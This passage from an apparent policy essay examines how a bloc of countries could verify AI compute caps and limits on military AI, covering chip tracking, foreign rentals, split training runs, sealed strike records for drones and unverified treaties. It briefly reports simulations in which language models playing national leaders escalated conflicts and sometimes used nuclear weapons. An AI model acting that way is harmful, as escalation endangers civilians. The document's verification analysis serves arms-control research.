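Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden data centres. They doubt that inspectors can reliably find such sites unless the number of chips that matters is very large, perhaps more than 50,000. Tracking is sensible for new chips, but it doesn't account for those that disappeared before the agreement began. These would become less dangerous as they wore out, though better training methods would let their owner do more with them in the meantime.

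The low cap would be more manageable if owners had a reason to declare their chips. The bloc could offer an amnesty for chips registered in the first six months, or buy old ones at a fair price. Inspectors could then concentrate on the smaller number of owners who had not come forward. An amnesty might bring in most of the universities and small companies that would otherwise complicate the search, though it would not persuade a government that wanted to keep a project secret.

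### Renting computers abroad

So far, the inspectors have looked only inside the bloc. A company in one of the ten countries could obey the cap at home and break it by using 10,000 rented chips in an eleventh country. Satellite pictures of the bloc and its electricity records would not show the violation.

Renting chips is also normal in the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use, and Epoch AI's ownership data list rented chips under the cloud company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes newer estimates of who uses the chips, but these cover only five of the largest developers, so a medium-sized company in the bloc would not appear in them.

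If the cap covered companies as well as territory, members could require companies based in the bloc to declare every large rental of computing power abroad and show their contracts and bills. Tax authorities and banks could look for payments that do not match the declarations, though a company that paid through a foreign subsidiary would be harder to catch.

To check what the rented chips had done, inspectors would need help from the cloud provider, which records how many chips each customer uses and for how long. The provider may need its government's permission to share those records. The American rule on remote access would be of limited use because it covers only customers from certain countries. Its limit of 750 H100s would also be too high for the invented bloc, since that many chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days.

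Foreign companies that rent chips inside the bloc are easier to check, because the data centre is under inspection and members can require its operator to know who its customers are. Members would have to agree on identical rules, however, or customers would choose the country with the least demanding checks.

### Training runs that cross borders

A developer can also split one training run across several sites. Suppose data centres in three member countries each perform 4 × 10^23 FLOP on the same model. Each national authority sees a run well below the cap, but the total is 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The joint inspectorate could detect this if it kept a total for each model across all member countries.

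Chips at different sites must exchange a lot of data to train a model together, so inspectors could look for heavy traffic between sites or limit it. This method is becoming less reliable because researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of about 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large run, so inspectors may have to monitor small data centres too. Training across sites matters little for a cap as low as 10^24 operations, since a single group of 5,000 chips could exceed it in six days.

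Checking compliance is harder when part of the training run takes place outside the bloc. A developer might do the first 9 × 10^23 FLOP abroad and finish the model at home, or move it back and forth. When a partly trained model arrives, the bloc could count all earlier training towards the cap and require the developer to prove how much had been done. Rerunning a sample of the foreign training would give some evidence, if the developer had kept the necessary copies and data. If it had not, the inspectorate could refuse permission for further training. That might be unfair to companies that build on a published foreign model without access to its records, so the bloc would need to accept reasonable estimates for well-known models.

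### Military data centres

Armed forces may refuse to let foreign inspectors near their computers. If one member kept 2,000 H100-equivalents at a closed base, those chips could perform about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, 25 times the bloc's cap. The other nine governments would have to rely on that member's assurance that it had not broken the limit. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the same chips would need four years to exceed it once, so the bloc could more easily tolerate a closed site of that size.

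Managed access, as at Resende, might be acceptable to some armies. Inspectors could count the chips on delivery and install a power meter outside the fence without learning anything about the programs inside. But foreign officials could still tell from the meter when the base was busy, which an army might consider sensitive in a crisis. Tests of such meters also used simulated data from a building with one dominant computing job, and a military site may run many.

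The bloc could also let armies run finished models in closed buildings but require them to train new ones at inspected sites. Scher and Thiergart recommend developing chips that can run models but not train them. If such chips became available and proved hard to modify, the bloc could allow only those in the closed buildings. Until then, it could limit the number of chips in each building. Under a training cap of 10^24 FLOP, a safe limit for a year of computing would be fewer than 80 H100-equivalents, far fewer than a large army is likely to accept.

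## How a limit on military AI could be checked

Counting the chips at a military base reveals little about its weapons, because an autonomous drone needs only a small processor. Suppose an army in a bloc owns 500 armed drones. Its pilots normally use software that requires an operator to watch the video and approve each strike. The army has also written a second version that lets the drone find and attack vehicles without approval. The bloc has banned the second version, so the other members need a way to find out which one the drones are running.

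Inspecting the aircraft would not show which version of the software it runs, because both versions use the same camera, processor and warhead. An inspector can see a gun, a bomb bay or mounts under the wings, which show that the drone can carry weapons. That would be enough if the bloc had banned all armed drones, and Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, thinks such a ban would be the best one to verify. But he counts around 40 countries that already own armed drones and will not give them up soon.

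Inspectors would learn more by reading the software, but armies would consider this far too intrusive, and their findings would soon be out of date. If the second version takes ten minutes to load, ten technicians could convert all 500 drones in a little over eight hours. Scharre and Lamberth point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) that a state can change software much faster than it can build missiles or enrichment plants.

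### Checks in peacetime

Inspectors might need to read only part of a drone's code. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) proposes dividing the drone into parts that stay secret and parts that inspectors may examine. The operating system and fuel management could stay secret. The part that releases weapons would be open to inspection, and every command to it would pass through a short program that inspectors can understand. The program might accept target coordinates from a navigation AI but accept an order to fire only from the operator.

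Inspectors would then trace the firing order back to its source. Here the source is on the ground, so they would also have to examine the operator's console, because the army could otherwise have a computer there send the approvals. Mittelsteadt admits that current weapons are probably not designed for such inspections and that armies would have to introduce the changes gradually, in new models.

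Inspectors could detect later changes by keeping a software fingerprint, or hash, of the approved code and checking the drone's code against it on their next visit. But the army could load the banned version between visits and restore the approved one before inspectors return. Mittelsteadt therefore suggests adding a permanent sensor that measures the faint radiation from the drone's electronics and reports any unfamiliar pattern. He cites research in which a similar method detected malicious software more than 99% of the time. On a real drone, however, worn parts and radar jammers could disturb the readings. An army at war may also want to update its software every few weeks, and each update would require a new inspection.

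Hardware is harder to change than software. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that special chips could let states prove to each other that their drones require a human decision, but this is still only a proposal. A simpler check would be to look for AI chips in the part of the drone that fires. This would work less well on small drones than on large ones, because small drones may be able to run AI on ordinary processors, as Mittelsteadt notes.

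Inspectors could also watch the drone in an exercise, but they would learn only that it waited for approval in those conditions, with that software. An army could program a drone to behave differently on a test range. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars, which it sold in the United States for about six years before regulators established that the software reduced pollution only when it detected an emissions test. Even an honest army may not know how software that learned from examples will behave in an untested situation.

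Fujimoto and Benz (2026) compare checking a limit on military AI with checking the treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked alike from outside, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable measurement that would show whether an advanced AI model will make a catastrophic decision in military use.

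Governments can also review their own weapons. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether a new weapon would be lawful to use. A serious review might stop an army from buying an unpredictable drone. But governments seldom publish their reviews, so neighbours learn little more than that a country's own lawyers approved the weapon. A bloc could require members to share summaries and to repeat the review whenever an update affects targeting.

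In peacetime, inspectors can most reliably check limits on features that they can see and armies cannot change quickly, such as the size, range, payload or number of drones. These checks do not require inspecting software. Scharre and Lamberth give the example of governments that fear swarms of small drones attacking people, which could ban all small armed drones, including remotely piloted ones. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missiles, because inspectors would have struggled to check a ban on only the nuclear-armed ones.

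The disadvantage is that armies would have to give up many weapons that nobody objects to. After the war in Ukraine, few armies would give up small remotely piloted drones. A ban on small armed drones would also be difficult to check, because soldiers in Ukraine have attached grenades to hobby drones.

### Records sealed at the time of an attack

Because inspections beforehand prove so little, Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed checking after an attack whether a person had ordered it. Their treaty would permit remotely operated weapons but require a human decision for each use of force. Altmann's later article describes how the scheme would work:

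1. An operator selects a target and orders the attack. The console records the video that the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A device on the console calculates a hash of this recording and adds the time. Its hardware and software are public, so Gubrud and Altmann call it a glass box.
3. The drone records the moment it fires and calculates a hash of its own data. Immediately after the attack, it also receives the console's hash over the radio link and stores it in a second glass box.
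4. The army keeps the recordings. An international inspectorate collects only the hashes, which reveal nothing about the attack.
5. Months later, when the recordings no longer have military value, the inspectorate asks for them and calculates the hashes again. If they match, nobody has altered the recordings since the attack.

If the console recorded an order at 14:03:07, a drone strike at 14:03:09 is consistent with a human decision, but if the drone fired at 14:03:05, it did not wait for the order.

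The inspectorate could choose attacks at random or ask about suspicious ones, such as those in which a drone reacted implausibly fast or a swarm split into more groups than the army had operators to control. Random selection is probably more important, because governments are reluctant to accuse each other. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member request a challenge inspection of another member, but Baker and colleagues note that none has ever taken place.

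The recordings would also give some idea of how carefully people had decided. If ten operators approved 200 strikes in two minutes, each had an average of six seconds per target. Inspectors could see what was on the screen during those seconds, but they could judge whether six seconds was enough only if the treaty set a standard.

An army could still cheat by using a drone without a glass box and denying that it owned the drone. Gubrud and Altmann want the inspectorate to register every remotely operated weapon, which would be very demanding for armies that use up cheap drones by the thousand. Many of these drones destroy themselves when they hit the target, so Altmann would have them send their data to the console just before impact.

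Matching the console's record of a strike order with the drone's evidence requires a working radio link. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* explains that autonomous weapons are especially useful where there isn't one. If jamming cuts the link a second after an operator orders a strike, the console will have a record of the order, but the drone's evidence may be missing. An army that had used autonomous drones could blame jamming for similar gaps. A bloc could require its members' drones to break off when they lose the link, but that would make them much less useful in heavily jammed areas.

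Altmann considers the cost negligible, since armies already record their remote attacks and software for calculating hashes is widely used. In 2024 he said the scheme still needed development, testing and a systematic study of cheating. No trial of the complete scheme seems to have been published by early December 2026. A bloc could start a trial without a treaty. Altmann suggests that states could first use the records to build confidence, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes. The bloc's members could try this in joint exercises, with some crews told to cheat.

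### Investigating an attack without the records

An outside power that attacked a member would be unlikely to hand over its recordings, so the bloc would have to rely on wreckage, witnesses, videos and intercepted radio signals, which can mislead. For example, a drone that strikes without a radio link may appear to be autonomous even though an operator chose its target. Some drones in Ukraine receive their commands through a long fibre-optic cable, and others fly only the last stretch alone, towards a target that an operator has chosen. In 2024, Altmann could say only that early autonomous weapons "may have been used" in Libya in 2020 and in Ukraine in 2023.

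Intelligence services have a better chance of detecting a large programme before a war. Gubrud and Altmann expected powerful autonomous weapons to need extensive testing that would be hard to hide. Their argument is more convincing for a new kind of swarm than for the update to the 500 drones, because the army could develop that update largely in simulation.

Even complete records might not explain why an attack went wrong. On 28 February 2026, during American and Israeli strikes on Iran, a Tomahawk missile destroyed a school in Minab. The Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead, more than 110 of them children. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) cites a Military Times investigation into the likely cause, which found that Maven, an AI system the Pentagon uses to analyse intelligence, had processed old data that still listed the school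 as a military site. According to the paper, people took part but in effect deferred to the system. A sealed record of such a strike could show a valid human order, and so compliance with a duty of human control. It would still help investigators see what information the people had and how long they looked at it.

### Three rules compared

The table compares a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, a requirement that humans control each attack, and a ban on AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

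| Rule | In peacetime | During a war | After an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomous weapons that target people | Inspectors can check sensors and size, but an army can quickly add software that recognises people | Casualties are visible, but not how the attacker chose them | Sealed records could show whether a person selected the target |
| Human control over each attack | Inspectors can examine consoles and firing commands and watch exercises | Very fast reactions or very large swarms can raise suspicion | Sealed records could show the order and what the operator saw |
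| No AI in nuclear launch decisions | Outsiders can see almost nothing | Outsiders can see almost nothing | Proof would come too late |

The ban on targeting people is easiest to check when the weapon cannot detect them. A missile that homes in on radar transmitters would need a different sensor to target soldiers. A drone with a camera can detect both lorries and people, so only its software determines which it attacks. After a strike, investigators would have to establish that the target was a person and that no human had selected it, so they would still need sealed records or something similar.

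This ban is at least fairly simple. Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans have generally lasted better than rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances. Early twentieth-century limits on submarines and aerial bombing allowed some attacks but not others, and they collapsed in wartime.

Of the possible limits, a duty of human control is best suited to checking with sealed records, but governments have not agreed on what control means. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that most governments at the 2025 Geneva talks supported the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Some, such as India and Israel, questioned whether this would apply during design, deployment and use alike. An inspector can check that somebody gave an order at a particular time, but would find it much harder to judge whether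 the control suited the context.

Gubrud and Altmann propose a stricter standard, under which the commander must have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment. This would give inspectors something definite to look for in the video, but armies that use AI to find targets would probably reject it. A bloc could instead require one recorded human order for each target. Six-second approvals would satisfy this crude rule, but inspectors could apply it consistently.

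Outsiders can hardly check the rule on AI in nuclear command. Scharre and Lamberth say that an adversary probably could not observe such restrictions. Even inspectors with access would have difficulty checking compliance, because software that analyses warnings can influence a launch decision without making it. Fujimoto and Benz report that the American plan for a joint military command network uses AI to organise and analyse information and aims to include nuclear command.

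*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) nevertheless calls nuclear command the clearest red line for military AI and supports a binding ban. Nuclear-armed states might comply with such a ban for their own safety. In September 1983, a Soviet computer system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm; sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alert. A government that wants officers to be able to make that judgment has a reason to keep machines out of the decision even without inspections. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, which also makes agreement easier than it would be for drones.

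### General-purpose models

A hospital and an air force can use the same language model, one to summarise patient notes and the other to sort intelligence about targets. Fujimoto and Benz note that arms manufacturers have formed partnerships with leading AI companies to put frontier models to military use. A cap on training compute would deny the hospital and the air force a larger model, but both could still use any model below the cap. To check for forbidden uses, inspectors would have to see what the air force asked the model, which could reveal military plans.

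A company that runs a model on its own servers may be able to see some of the model's military use. A bloc could require companies on its territory to declare their military contracts and report what services they provide. The bloc would learn much less about an army that runs its own copy in a closed building.

Fujimoto and Benz suggest that compute may be a better guide to danger in military systems than in AI generally, and propose research to find out. They could be right about systems that plan operations or advise commanders, because these may depend on the largest models. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations in which language models, playing national leaders, escalated conflicts and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The results are a reason to test such advisers carefully, although the models are now old and the crises were invented. A compute limit looks unsuitable for small drones,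 because a developer can train software that recognises vehicles with far less compute than most proposed caps allow.

### Are unverified agreements worth having?

Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Quantify* that an arms control agreement is "only as strong as its ability to verify compliance". Altmann argues that verification is essential because a state that secretly kept banned weapons could defeat one that had given them up. Fearing this, even honest governments would secretly keep some. Doubts about verification can also prevent a treaty from taking effect. They were a major issue in 1999, when the US Senate rejected the treaty banning nuclear tests.

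The strongest evidence for their view is the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a very large secret weapons programme, which Russia's president acknowledged in 1992. Negotiations on inspections failed in 2001, after the United States rejected the draft. Fujimoto and Benz blame the convention's difficulties partly on the overlap between peaceful biology and weapons research, and on the many private laboratories that can do both. They expect verification to be even harder for military AI, since software is intangible and changes quickly.

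Other agreements have held without inspectors. Gubrud and Altmann list the bans on blinding lasers, expanding bullets and weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays, all of which states regularly respect. Scharre and Lamberth think the laser ban succeeded partly because it took little away from armies, which may still use lasers that dazzle people temporarily. They also think fear of retaliation in kind restrains governments more than the threat of legal consequences does. Governments must notice a breach before they can retaliate, but this does not have to involve formal inspections. If an army began blinding soldiers with lasers, doctors would see the injuries.

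Governments often accept agreements that nobody verifies. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements concluded between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. The figure comes from a two-day research workshop and does not measure how many of those agreements governments kept. The same data include 17 new agreements with independent verification from the 1990s and none from the 2000s. A bloc that insisted on strong inspections before agreeing to any limit might therefore wait a long time.

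Autonomous weapons resemble biological weapons more than blinding lasers in that an army can prepare to break a ban in ordinary-looking buildings and would gain more in battle than it would from blinding people. Some cheating is therefore likely. But a neighbour that secretly loaded new software onto 500 drones would gain only a limited advantage, mostly where jamming is heavy. Countries that do not expect to fight each other could accept that risk if they kept guns and interceptors that also work against drones that have no radio link. A country next to a hostile army would have more reason to want sealed records, or the right to keep similar weapons itself.
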